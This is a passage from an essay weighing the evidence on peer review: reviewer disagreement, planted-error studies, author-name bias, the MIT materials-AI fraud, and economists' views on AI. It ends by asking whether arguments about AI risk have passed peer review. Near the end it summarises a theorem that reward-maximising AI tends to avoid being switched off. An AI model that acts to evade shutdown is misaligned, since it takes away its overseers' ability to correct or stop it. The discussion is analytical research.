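To find out why the 2014 committees disagreed, Cortes and Lawrence divided each reviewer's score into three parts: the quality on which a paper's reviewers agreed, the reviewer's general severity or generosity, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed the severity, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. Two reviewers can disagree without either being mistaken, since one may care more about originality and the other about rigour. Even co-authors who submitted several papers together in 2021 disagreed about which was better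 roughly a third of the time.

Cortes and Lawrence pointed out that two committees could agree completely without judging quality, for example by both choosing the papers with the most references. So they compared the 2014 scores with how often each paper had been cited seven years later. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between score and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. Among the 680 rejected papers they could trace, it was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

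They concluded that reviewers were good at identifying weak papers and poor at identifying strong ones. That may be a little hard on the reviewers, because every accepted paper had already scored fairly well, and a measure tends to predict less among people or papers that have passed a cutoff on it. Height, for example, strongly affects who gets into a professional basketball league but does little to predict who will be the best player there.

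Results from medicine are more favourable to reviewers. Siler, Lee and Bero (2014), in *Measuring the effectiveness of scientific gatekeeping*, followed manuscripts submitted to three elite medical journals and judged that editors and reviewers "generally made good decisions". Physics Today's *Journal rejection doesn't imply lack of article importance* reports that the journals accepted 62 of 1,008 submissions, and that other journals later published 757 of those they rejected. On average, the accepted papers drew more citations than the rejected ones, and papers rejected after review drew more than those editors rejected without review.

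But the three journals had rejected all 14 of the most cited papers. They had accepted only 62 (7.6%) of the 819 papers that were eventually published anywhere. If their decisions had nothing to do with citations, we would expect about one acceptance among the top 14, with about a one in three chance of none. People often cite the 14 rejections as proof that reviewers can't recognize important work, without mentioning the low acceptance rate. The result is still disappointing, since journals that could identify the very best papers should have accepted several of them. Referees had little part in it, however, because editors had rejected 12 of the 14 without sending them out for review.

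A larger comparison also favours peer review. *The effectiveness of journals as arbiters of scientific impact* compares rejected manuscripts with other papers in the journals that eventually published them. On average, the rejected manuscripts received about 40% as many citations as the median paper in the same journal. Clancy (2023), in *September 2023 Updates*, reviewed evidence on completed research projects and found that those with better review scores had better outcomes, though the correlation was not very strong.

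Citations measure how much attention a paper gets, and researchers also cite papers to refute them, so a provocative but mistaken argument about AI could be cited many times. Testing whether referees catch mistakes requires papers with known mistakes.

### Planted errors

In *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers*, Godlee (1998) took a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, introduced eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses each. No reviewer spotted more than five, according to *The Peer Review Process*. Hiding the authors' identities from reviewers or requiring reviewers to sign their reports made no significant difference to the average.

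*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger test, with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *The BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers over the course of the study, and every paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some had face-to-face training, some had a self-taught course and some had neither, but training helped only slightly.

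These results are bad, but a reviewer may need to find only one or two of the nine major errors to reject a paper. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection had noticed the most commonly detected error, a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers can therefore do reasonably well at rejecting papers with many flaws while missing most of those flaws.

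A careful argument with a single fatal flaw is harder to catch. In the first paper, the average reviewer found about 29% of the major errors. If three referees work independently and each has a 29% chance of noticing a given flaw, the chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.29)³ ≈ 64%.

Even that is optimistic, because some errors are much easier to find than others. If every referee notices the obvious errors and hardly any notice the subtle ones, adding referees helps less than the formula suggests. Subtle errors matter most for the many arguments about AI risk that depend on a series of steps, because these arguments fail if any one step is wrong.

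Every reviewer in both experiments got a damaged paper, so the results don't show how often the same reviewers would have rejected a sound one. A referee who rejected everything would do very well on such a test. We therefore can't use either experiment to calculate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely reviewers are to accept a sound paper than an unsound one.

### The same paper under two names

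Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, measured how much an author's name affects reviewers. They used a finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, his former doctoral student, who had 42 citations when they wrote it. The researchers invited more than 3,300 people in the field to review the paper, and 821 agreed. *Pandora's Box* reports that 38.5% accepted when the invitation named Smith, 30.7% when it gave no name and 28.5% when it named Inoua. The researchers also took people who had agreed without seeing a name and randomly gave them a copy that listed Smith, Inoua or nobody as the author, so that the name could not affect who agreed to review each version.

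All the reviewers read the same text. When only Smith's name appeared on it, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when no name appeared and 65% when only Inoua's did.

An author's record may be real evidence that busy reviewers are right to use, but using it makes their approval less useful as independent evidence. A reader who already knows that an author is famous and then counts the reviewers' approval is partly counting the fame twice. Reviewers' use of an author's record also matters for arguments about AI, whose authors often lack academic posts. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?*, which covers 71 leading computer science conferences, found that people new to a conference were under-represented where reviewers could see authors' names. Hiding the names should help, but a referee can easily identify the author of an argument that has been circulating online for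 years.

### Review as a source of corrections

Referees help decide which papers a journal accepts, but they also tell authors what is wrong, and a paper can improve as a result even if the journal rejects it. *Assessing peer review by gauging the fate of rejected manuscripts* distinguishes these two functions and notes that following rejected papers to their next journal can show whether the first journal's referees improved them.

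Another way to measure the improvement is to compare an early version of a paper, such as a preprint or first submission, with the published one. *Unpacking P-Hacking and Publication Bias* (2023), using data on submissions to economics journals, found that the whole review process had little effect on the distribution of papers' test statistics. That distribution should have changed if referees were catching researchers who had tweaked their analyses to get a publishable result. The typical gain from review may therefore be small, though test statistics are only one part of a paper.

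More structured review may do a little better. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* cites an experiment in which an extra review against a reporting checklist may have improved papers slightly, though the result was inconclusive.

Comparisons of early and published versions may understate what review does for the literature as a whole. Clancy describes preprint servers as mostly holding papers on their way to journals. People who post there already write for referees and may have fixed the obvious problems before posting. Review could do much more to improve an essay whose writer never expected a referee to read it, but the essay could also need so much work that referees would give up on it. Comparing preprints with published papers can't show which is more likely.

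The distinction also affects what Cowen can reasonably ask for. An author could get corrections without a journal's acceptance, by paying specialists or accepting Cowen's offer to referee for free. But a reader who cannot check an argument mostly needs the journal's filter, because private corrections don't show the public that an independent reviewer was satisfied.

### Should journals stop reviewing papers before they publish them?

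The philosophers of science Remco Heesen and Liam Kofi Bright think the evidence for peer review is so thin that journals should stop using it to decide what gets published. *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?* (Heesen and Bright 2021) proposes that authors publish a paper by posting it in an online archive when they think it is ready. Other researchers would comment, and authors would post revised versions. Journals would then choose papers from the archive for curated collections, using referees at that stage. Parts of mathematics and physics already work roughly like this, and journal publication there is almost an afterthought.

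Heesen and Bright judge a system by how much knowledge scientists produce and how quickly. They expect that ending peer review before publication would let researchers build on new results without waiting for referees, and choose how much time to spend reviewing. Careers would depend less on the verdict of two or three people and more on how the whole field responded over the years. They also argue that nobody has shown there would be many losses. Referees often disagree, articles in top journals are retracted more often than others, and reviewers rarely catch fraud, partly because they read the paper rather than repeat the work.

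Critics of peer review sometimes overstate their case. Some write that one reviewer's opinion of a manuscript generally doesn't predict another's. That may be true of some medical journals, but at NeurIPS in 2014, the average scores that two committees gave the same papers had a correlation of 0.55. Papers that journals reject also tend to attract fewer citations later. A noisy filter can still be worth having, depending on its drawbacks.

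Heesen and Bright say they are less sure about two other consequences. First, outsiders such as journalists and policymakers would lose the field's stamp of approval. Heesen and Bright reply that this stamp often creates false confidence, and that journals could replace it with a better-considered one by selecting papers later. Second, researchers might read only authors who were already famous if journals no longer drew attention to unknown ones. They call for more research on both.

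Rowbottom (2022), in *Peer review may not be such a bad idea*, objected that Heesen and Bright had left out the harm to knowledge from changing systems, overlooked ways in which review before publication helps to avoid bias, and not considered the harm from the much larger number of papers that scientists would publish. The experiment with Smith and Inoua supports the objection about bias, because the paper did better with no name on it than with the novice's name. A journal can hide the author's name before publication, but this is much harder once the paper is public with the name on it. Heesen and Bright can answer that many journals don't hide names now.

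The objection about numbers is hard to assess without knowing how many more papers people would post. Limited space in printed journals used to be a reason to select papers before publication, and Desmond (2024) points out that online publishing has removed it. But readers' time is still limited, and someone has to tell them what is worth reading.

Habgood-Coote calls the two sides of this debate revolutionaries and reformers. Neither side gives much support to the idea that an argument deserves no attention until referees have approved it. Even Rowbottom's objections concern how a whole system of publication should work, and someone can want journals to keep their referees and still read a good preprint. Heesen and Bright still want papers to be reviewed, but by scientists after publication, with journals then selecting the good ones. Most online essays about AI are published immediately,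 as Heesen and Bright propose, but don't then go through anything as organized as this review and selection.

### How far this applies to arguments about AI

Medical trials are fairly easy to referee. Researchers have agreed for decades on how to assign patients to treatments and count the results, so a reviewer can look for familiar mistakes. Schroter and colleagues found that reviewers were especially likely to miss errors about a study's context, which are less standard. Arguments that advanced AI systems will seek power, or that automation will cause explosive economic growth, are much more like the discussion of a study's context than like a method for assigning patients.

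*Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes an older experiment that comes closer to what referees would have to do with an argument about AI. In it, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that a made-up manuscript's results did not support its conclusions. In a small preliminary study, *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur distinguished errors in a study from errors in the background beliefs that make its conclusion plausible. The journal's reviewers dealt well with the first kind but were much less aware of the second. The study covered only reviews of papers the journal went on to publish, so it can't show what every reviewer missed. Its finding is still relevant because arguments about future AI depend heavily on background beliefs.

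Referees in other fields do respond to some signs of quality. In *The effect of manuscript characteristics on quality assessment of scientific manuscripts*, psychologists rated studies with larger samples slightly higher and gave no extra credit for statistically significant results. A conceptual argument has no sample size, so referees have to rely more on their own judgment of what is plausible. If personal opinion accounted for half the variation in NeurIPS scores, even though most of those papers contained experiments or proofs, it could well account for more in scores for a paper about the long-term behaviour of AI systems that haven't been built.

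People who write about strange possibilities often suspect that referees will penalise them for it, and the evidence is mixed. *The present and future of peer review* (Aczel, 2025) cites early research that found biases against new ideas and in favour of well-known authorities. But *Is novel research worth doing?*, which used submissions to 49 journals, found that reviewers' recommendations had little to do with a paper's novelty, and in physics slightly favoured papers that combined novelty with convention. Those submissions were scientific papers with familiar kinds of evidence, though, and an unusual combination of topics in biology is a much milder kind of novelty than a claim about human extinction.

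Forecasts pose an additional problem because a referee can check the data and arithmetic, and can ask why one assumption is 10% and not 40%, but cannot check whether the event will happen. A referee who approves a forecast is therefore approving the method used to make it. This review is useful, since a forecast with a coding error or a hidden assumption deserves less trust, but it can't show that the method produces accurate forecasts.

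Nobody seems to have run a large planted-error experiment on arguments of this kind, though it would be fairly cheap. A researcher could take several essays about AI, some alarming and some reassuring, and either remove a necessary premise or add a contradiction in half the copies. Philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers would then referee them without knowing whether their copies had been altered. Comparing their verdicts would show how much more often referees pass a sound argument than a broken one, and whether they look harder for mistakes when they dislike the conclusion.

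## How does academic economics decide which arguments count?

Cowen wants people who worry about AI to do what academics do, but in his own field, economists rarely wait for referees before using each other's work. An economist posts a finished draft online as a working paper, presents it at seminars, revises it and sends it to a journal. By the time the journal accepts it, other economists may have been citing it for years.

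The best-known series of working papers comes from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organization. The NBER describes the papers as preliminary results, meant to encourage discussion and suggestions for revision, and warns that they have not had the review its official publications get. In Marginal Revolution's *Slow economists, crowding each other out* (2021), Cowen quoted a study of the series by Lester Lusher, Winnie Yang and Scott Carrell. They concluded from viewing and download patterns that research now spreads largely through working papers, as it once did through journals. They also found that when the NBER releases more papers in a week, each one gets fewer downloads and less press attention, and later does worse in journal publication and citations. The number of papers released that week has no bearing on whether an argument is right, so luck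 partly explains what looks like the profession's judgment.

Much of the criticism happens in seminars, where specialists interrupt with questions and the speaker has to answer on the spot. A good audience can find a flaw in an hour that a referee would take months to report. But nobody publishes the questions, so a reader of the paper can't tell how hard the audience challenged it. People who write about AI risk for online readers usually go without both seminars and peer review. Cowen might do better to complain about the lack of seminars, since his colleagues rely on them before a paper is published.

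An economist who refuses to consider an argument until referees have approved it therefore demands more than most economists ask of each other. Cowen can reply that people who post working papers are already writing for referees. Their careers depend on satisfying those referees, so they have more to lose than an essayist does.

### Five journals and a long wait

Economists care a great deal about journals when they hire and promote people. Five general journals matter most: *Econometrica*, the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, the *American Economic Review*, the *Review of Economic Studies* and the *Journal of Political Economy*. In *Publishing and Promotion in Economics*, Heckman and Moktan (2020) followed the careers of economists hired by the top 35 American departments and found that articles in these five journals strongly influenced who got tenure. They thought the journals were an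 unreliable screen because a substantial share of influential work appears elsewhere. They also thought that relying on them rewards careerism over creativity.

Getting a paper into a top economics journal takes a long time. Glenn Ellison showed in 2002 that the process had slowed, and traced much of the slowdown to journals asking for more and more revisions. *Publishing Economics* (Hadavand, Hamermesh and Wilson, 2022) compares economics with other fields. Its figures for time to acceptance cover four of the top five journals and the *Review of Economics and Statistics*.

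| Journals | Average time from submission to acceptance, 2012–13 | Recent acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leading economics journals | More than two years | 6% (top five) |
| Three leading journals in political science and psychology | Slightly more than one year | 10% |
| *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* | Six months | 8% and 15% |

The slowest economics paper took seven years and five months to be accepted. When Hadavand and colleagues looked again at articles from 2020, the average wait in economics had risen slightly. At that average, a paper about ChatGPT submitted the week it was released, in November 2022, would have been accepted around the start of 2025, when much better models had replaced the one it described.

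Authors cause a lot of the delay. Hadavand and colleagues obtained the full histories of 241 articles from three of the top five economics journals. The typical paper went through three rounds, and nearly a quarter went through four. Papers of middling speed spent about 10 months with the journal and 10 with their authors, while the slowest spent 18 months with the journal and 26 with their authors. Publication can also be faster. *AER: Insights*, the *American Economic Review*'s sister journal for shorter papers, took an average of four months to accept the papers it published in 2020 and 2021. An author with a short, finished argument about AI therefore can't simply say that journals take years, though the four-month average excludes time lost to rejections elsewhere.

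The top five journals now desk-reject about half of all submissions, a practice that was almost unknown there until the 1990s. Hadavand and colleagues note that editors reject many papers for being insufficiently interesting rather than for containing errors. When a journal accepts only 6% of submissions, an outsider learns very little from a rejection. If half of submissions are sound, and the journal accepts 9% of those and 3% of the rest, a rejection lowers the probability that a paper is sound from 50% to about 48%.

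In 2020, Hadavand and colleagues released a working paper related to their study of slow publishing. Cowen posted the study's abstract for his readers in August 2021, but the *Journal of Economic Literature* did not publish it until 2024. Cowen had no good reason to wait for the journal.

### What a formal model does for an argument

Economists also judge an argument by its form. In a verbal argument, a word can change meaning halfway through, or the conclusion can depend on an assumption the author never mentions. A formal model makes both faults easier to catch, because anyone who knows the mathematics can check each step. They can also change one assumption and see how the conclusion changes.

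Take the claim that AI will speed up research, which will produce better AI, and so on until growth explodes. Economists often describe research with an equation like this one, where *A* is the level of technology and *S* is the amount of research effort:

d*A*/d*t* = *δ* *S* *A*^*φ*.

Here *δ* is a positive constant, and *φ* captures how past discoveries affect the next one. If old ideas make new ones easier to find, *φ* is positive. If researchers have already picked the easy ideas, it is negative. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of technology:

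*g* = *δ* *S* *A*^(*φ* − 1).

With a fixed number of human researchers and *φ* below 1, growth slows down as technology improves. Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that the amount of AI people can run rises in proportion to technology, so that *S* = *sA* for some constant *s*. The growth rate becomes

*g* = *δ* *s* *A*^*φ*.

If *φ* is negative, growth still slows, and if it is zero, growth stays constant. If it is even slightly positive, growth keeps accelerating and, in the equation, technology becomes infinite at a finite date. Two people could argue about self-improving AI without noticing that they disagree about the sign of *φ*. Once they notice, they can look for evidence in the history of research.

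The assumption that *S* = *sA* matters just as much, and the algebra provides no support for it. If some research still needs people, or experiments that take a fixed number of months, research effort will grow more slowly than technology and the explosion may never happen. Someone has to argue for or against the assumption in words, using whatever evidence there is about AI.

This is why modelling alone hasn't led economists to agree. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) cites a model by Daron Acemoglu of MIT, a Nobel laureate, in which AI adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth in the near term. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimate 0.5 to 1.3 points. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia has a model in which productivity could grow by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the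 gains. Korinek, unlike Acemoglu, assumes AI that can do nearly all the work people do. A referee could check every line of both models and approve both, because each result could follow correctly from its own assumptions.

Still, a reader who compares the two can find the assumption that separates them in an afternoon, which isn't possible with most pairs of essays about AI. That is why Cowen's request for a model of AI catastrophe makes sense, and the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have since written one that includes human extinction. A model can show what a person has to believe to expect a catastrophe, though it won't settle how likely one is.

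### Economists' complaints about their own standards

Some of the strongest criticism of these norms comes from economists who did very well under them. In *Sins of Omission and the Practice of Economics* (*Journal of Economic Literature*, 2020), the Nobel laureate George Akerlof argued that the profession rewards "hard" (precise) work over "soft" work, even when the soft work addresses a more important question. Referees and promotion committees find it easier to agree on whether a proof is correct than on whether a question matters, so economists choose problems that suit precise methods and neglect the rest.

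If Akerlof is right, economists would have neglected AI catastrophe whether or not it was a serious danger, because there is no data on past cases and studying it takes some computer science, some politics and some guesswork about institutions. The lack of an economics literature on it would then be poor evidence that the arguments are bad, though they aren't necessarily good. Precise methods became popular partly because weak arguments survive easily without them, and a subject that is hard to study precisely may collect many weak arguments.

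Paul Romer, another Nobel laureate, made almost the opposite complaint in *Mathiness in the Theory of Economic Growth* (2015). He accused several prominent growth theorists of using mathematics as decoration. He thought a good model connects each symbol tightly to a word, and each word to something in the world. In "mathiness", these connections are loose, so an author can prove one thing and claim another. One of his examples was a model with an extra input to production called "location", which he thought had no clear meaning. He worried that readers who could not tell the two kinds of paper apart would eventually stop trusting any mathematical theory.

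Romer's complaint is a warning for anyone who answers Cowen by adding equations to an essay. An author can label a variable "alignment" or "deception" and derive a prediction of disaster, and the result will look more scientific than the essay. But readers learn little from the mathematics unless the author can say how to measure the variable. Most of the papers Romer criticized had appeared in leading journals, so referees don't reliably prevent this.

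Referees have also turned away some of the field's best work. Joshua Gans and George Shepherd asked leading economists, including Akerlof, about their rejections and published the answers in 1994 as *How Are the Mighty Fallen*. Akerlof's paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars, explains how a market can break down when sellers know more than buyers. Two journals rejected it as trivial. A third objected that if the paper were correct, economics would be different. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in 1970, and it later won Akerlof the Nobel Prize. Journals also rejected Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on how to price options, which became one of the foundations of modern finance.

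Gans and Shepherd collected these stories, which are popular with people who distrust journals, only from people who went on to succeed. A list of papers that deserved rejection would be much longer, but nobody has made one. Journals also eventually published both of these papers, because the authors kept submitting them. The stories are a good reason to ignore one editor's verdict on an argument about AI, but they don't help an author who has never sent the argument to an editor.

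Papers accepted by the top five journals can still be wrong. Hindustan Times' *AI is swallowing maths. Is economics next?*, a reprint from The Economist, reports that a research-verification firm used several AI models to check a random sample of 100 papers these journals accepted in the first nine months of 2026. A person then reviewed the serious errors. One paper in ten contained at least one grave error. A sceptic might have expected a much worse result after the planted-error experiments in medicine, but nobody ran the same check on the rejected papers, so we can't tell how much of the result is due to refereeing.

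### The student, the laureate and the materials laboratory

The working-paper system's worst recent failure involved a paper about AI. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described an experiment in which a large, unnamed American company gave 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool that suggested recipes for materials with the properties they specified. According to the paper, scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, which led to 39% more patent filings and 17% more prototypes. The paper also reported that the best scientists gained the most and that many scientists enjoyed their work less.

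Economists had been short of data like this. Acemoglu called the paper "fantastic", and his MIT colleague David Autor said he was "floored". Dugan and Lahart explain in *An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study* that the results didn't support either man's views. Autor hoped that AI would narrow the gap between workers, but the results showed the gap widening. Acemoglu doubted that AI would raise productivity much, but the results showed a large increase. Readers usually take it as a good sign when experts praise a result that goes against their own views.

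The paper then spread unusually quickly for the work of a second-year student. Toner-Rodgers presented it at an NBER seminar, a witness cited it in testimony to Congress, and the journal *Nature* covered it. According to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*, the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service also referred to it. Cowen posted the abstract on his blog, where none of the commenters saw anything wrong. In the paper, Toner-Rodgers thanked 21 people and two seminar audiences for their help.

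Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who had led machine-learning teams at Amazon, did see something wrong. He thought the tool sounded too good for the date when the company had supposedly introduced it. He knew of only two American materials companies, 3M and Corning, that employed so many scientists, and he couldn't see why either would keep quiet about such a success. On 5 January 2025, he emailed his doubts to Acemoglu and Autor.

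The two professors looked into it and took the case to MIT's disciplinary committee in February. Corning, meanwhile, had filed a complaint over the web address corningresearch.com, which somebody could have used to send emails that appeared to come from the company. The UN agency that heard the case found that Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered the address. On 16 May, MIT declared in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had no confidence in the data or the research. Toner-Rodgers had already left. He told other students that the data were real and that he had faked only the data-use agreement, after the company tried to pull out. Corning and 3M told Dugan and Lahart that they had run no such experiment and given him no data.

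After MIT's announcement, the clues looked obvious. Ben Shindel, a materials scientist, listed many of them the same day in *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a post on the blog The BS Detector. Few companies do so much research on materials ranging from metals to biological materials. A company that had run such a large trial would probably publish it, or at least not give it to one first-year student. The paper used a single scale to measure how new each material was, although new alloys and new plastics differ from older ones in quite different ways. Nearly every result was clean and pointed in the expected direction, which is rare in real data.

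Readers could spot some of the clues without knowing materials science. One table gave an estimate of 0.195 with a standard error of 0.105 and marked it as significant at the 1% level. The estimate is only 1.86 times its standard error, and even the looser 5% level usually requires 1.96. Dugan and Lahart also compared two early drafts. The number of teams the scientists worked in fell from 421 in the April 2024 draft to 221 in the September draft, and the share of ideas that came from AI fell from "more than three-quarters" to 57%.

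Readers in this case relied mostly on other people's reputations. Acemoglu and Autor are experts on technology and work, and they could judge whether the statistical methods suited the question and whether the answer was interesting. They were not experts on how a materials laboratory operates, which is what exposed the paper. Their praise then reached people who knew even less about laboratories. Hardwig thought that any chain of trust has to end with someone who has looked at the evidence, but here only the student seems to have seen any. Elkan also had strong credentials, but he was not an economist, so a rule of listening only to economists would have excluded him.

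Cowen could use the case as an argument for peer review. MIT reminded readers in its announcement that preprints have not been peer reviewed, and Acemoglu and Autor wrote that the paper was influencing discussion of AI and science even though no refereed journal had published it. But the paper was already under submission at the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, and Toner-Rodgers's website stated that the journal had asked him to revise and resubmit it. His website is not a reliable source, but if that is true, the referees had read the paper and wanted a revised version. Shindel thinks it would have passed if it had attracted less attention, because an economics journal would probably have sent it to economists, but nobody can know. Many journals now ask for the data before they publish, which might have stopped him unless he had claimed that the data were confidential.

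The preprint let Elkan read the paper within weeks, but correcting the record took longer. His correspondence and MIT's investigation were private, and for more than four months people went on citing a paper that its most famous admirers had reason to doubt. Toner-Rodgers presented it again in March, at a workshop on materials science and AI. A journal would have had a routine for retracting the paper, but only an author can withdraw one from arXiv. Toner-Rodgers had not done so when MIT told him to, so the university had to ask arXiv to act. ArXiv then removed the paper, according to an editor's note on *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025), a podcast episode from The Atlantic about the findings.

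MIT's economists have since discussed checking students' raw data. This would help catch invented experiments, since readers of an empirical paper otherwise have to take the author's word that the data exist. It matters less for most arguments about AI catastrophe, which rest on reasoning that readers can examine for themselves.

### How economists changed their minds about AI

For several years most economists thought talk of AI transforming the economy was exaggerated. By the spring of 2026 many were less sure. Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* (2026), reprinted from The New York Times, describes why some of them shifted. Alex Imas of the University of Chicago changed his mind in late 2024, when OpenAI released a model that could reason through a problem step by step. Molly Kinder, who studies AI at the Brookings Institution, tried the newest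 tools and realized she no longer needed students to do her basic research. Both had used the technology and found it could do things they hadn't expected, and neither mentioned a journal article.

Karger and colleagues surveyed economists about AI progress at about that time, between October 2025 and February 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the survey, says the respondents were 69 economists, 52 people from AI companies and policy organizations, 38 forecasters with very good records and 401 members of the public. The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant. In the moderate one, it can do almost any freelance programming job that would take an expert five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. On average, the economists gave moderate or rapid progress a 61.4% chance.

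Even so, they did not expect the economy to change very much. The median forecast for American growth was 2.5% a year in every group, a little above the 2.0% that government agencies and private forecasters typically predict for the medium run. When the researchers asked economists to assume rapid progress, their forecast for 2050 rose to 3.5%, which would double the economy in about 20 years instead of 28. They also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth. These changes are big, but the United States has seen similar growth and inequality before. If economists accept that machines will outdo people at most tasks and still add only one percentage point to growth, they don't believe in the explosion that *φ* above zero would produce.

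The survey's design also made it possible to find out what people disagreed about. Let *p* be the chance that a person gives to each scenario, and *y* the growth that the person expects in it. The person's overall forecast should then be

*p*(slow) × *y*(slow) + *p*(moderate) × *y*(moderate) + *p*(rapid) × *y*(rapid).

Two people can disagree because they have different beliefs about AI or different beliefs about the economy. In a survey of experts, Karger and colleagues found that beliefs about the economy accounted for most of the disagreement about the long run. Tom Cunningham, an economist at the AI research group METR, had argued the reverse. If the survey is right, better evidence about what AI can do would leave much of the dispute unresolved, and economists themselves would have to write the missing literature. The survey is a working paper from the Chicago Fed, which notes on the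 first page that it does not edit working papers.

Cunningham, Korinek, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto and Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organized a public statement that came out on 13 July 2026. In Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), they announced more than 200 signatures from economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* reports that the statement soon had nearly 2,000 signatories, including Cowen. The statement is 88 words long. AP fairly called it an open letter, since it offered no model or data.

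The signatories committed to very little about the future. Each prediction in the statement is hedged with "may" or "could", including the one about AI transforming the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They gave no probabilities, so an economist who puts the chance at 5% and one who puts it at 95% could both sign. Only the closing recommendation to act now is unconditional.

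Acemoglu's signature attracted attention because he had long been the best-known sceptic, but it is weaker evidence of a change of mind than it seems. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* reports that he still doubts AI will advance as fast as its promoters claim, although recent progress has made him worry more about office jobs. He also has a reason to sign that doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. He thinks AI companies are trying to replace workers when they should be building tools that help them, and the statement asks for AI that "complements humans".

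The organizers' reason for not waiting is a common one in the debate about AI risk. Korinek, who is on leave at the AI company Anthropic, said in the announcement that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". Cochrane replied on X that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and that he was glad nobody had tried to steer the steam engine. His objection is a good one against the request for guardrails, since the signatories proposed no specific policy, but a poor one against their request that economists study the subject.

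## Have arguments about the dangers of AI been through peer review?

Many arguments about the dangers of AI have been through peer review, so Cowen was wrong if he meant that people worried about AI have refused to publish. Philosophers, economists and machine learning researchers have all published peer-reviewed papers on the subject, including some that argue the danger is overstated. His complaint has some historical truth, though, because the first people to work on the problem full-time deliberately did most of their thinking outside papers.

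### Were papers worth the time?

The Singularity Institute, the small non-profit where Yudkowsky worked, argued with its supporters about academic publication in 2012. One supporter called academic papers a terrible way to discuss the safety of advanced AI because journals were slow, few people outside universities could get the articles, hardly anyone read them, and academics rewarded conformity. The supporter had just spoken to a graduate student who had spent hundreds of hours over a year trying to publish one paper.

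Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the institute, defended publishing papers but conceded that almost all the research happened on mailing lists and forums and in conversation. He had recently talked for three hours with Yudkowsky and two others, and thought they had covered more ground than a 20-page paper could, because they shared so much background that nobody had written up. When he listed his reasons for publishing papers, he didn't even think of producing original research.

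Muehlhauser's reasons were mostly about readers. Famous scientists receive a stream of grand theories from strangers, and many use peer review to decide which to read. Papers had also brought in people who mattered to the cause, including two who came through *Astronomical Waste*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in the journal *Utilitas* in 2003. Writing for a journal also made Muehlhauser clearer and more careful about citing earlier work. He contrasted this with one of Yudkowsky's best-known proposals, which cited nobody although philosophers had discussed the same questions for centuries. Referees had given him both useful and useless comments on two book chapters, and he thought the chapters were much better as a result. But he would send a paper to another journal rather than spend 30 hours on revisions that he thought didn't improve it.

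The institute did publish, but largely to present ideas it had already worked out. A better complaint than Cowen's is that referees saw a summary of the argument, while the reasoning behind it stayed in conversations that no outsider could check.

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, made a similar point from inside the field in 2023. He urged people working on AI safety to write in a form that academics could recognize and use. He offered one explanation, which he called cynical, for why some don't publish: it gives them a moat around their research, because anyone who wants to work on the topic has to talk to them, and nobody more skilled is likely to demolish it. That is close to Cowen's suspicion that the worriers feel insecure about their arguments, although Krueger said he was not accusing anyone of bad motives.

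His readers found the moat far-fetched, since anyone could read the forum posts for free. They offered the more mundane explanation that formatting a paper and dealing with a conference is tedious, and that people may exaggerate the burden because they dislike it. One researcher who had written no refereed papers in two years of full-time work said the decision was easy. He still talked to plenty of neuroscientists, who sometimes told him that he might be the first person outside their own circle and the referees to have read their paper in detail.

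Another reader replied that this was the wrong calculation. The author does the work of publishing while other people get most of the benefit, so authors will publish too little even if each judges their own interests correctly. The same reader thought that a lot of forum work would fail review because it repeated research its authors had never heard of. Both sides could be right about different people, but nobody had counted how many people each side was right about.

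### What referees have approved

One of the most cited results is a theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, a paper by Alexander Turner and colleagues that appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2021. Suppose an AI can go left, where it is switched off, or right, where it can choose among three other outcomes. If the four outcomes have random rewards, the best one will be on the right three times in four. An AI that maximizes its reward will avoid the off switch in those cases, even if it has no special wish to survive. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that most reward functions favour keeping options open when the environment has certain symmetries.

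Referees could check that proof, but even a correct proof may not apply to real AI systems, since engineers don't pick rewards at random and training doesn't produce perfect maximizers. Turner himself has since warned against using it to draw conclusions about trained networks.

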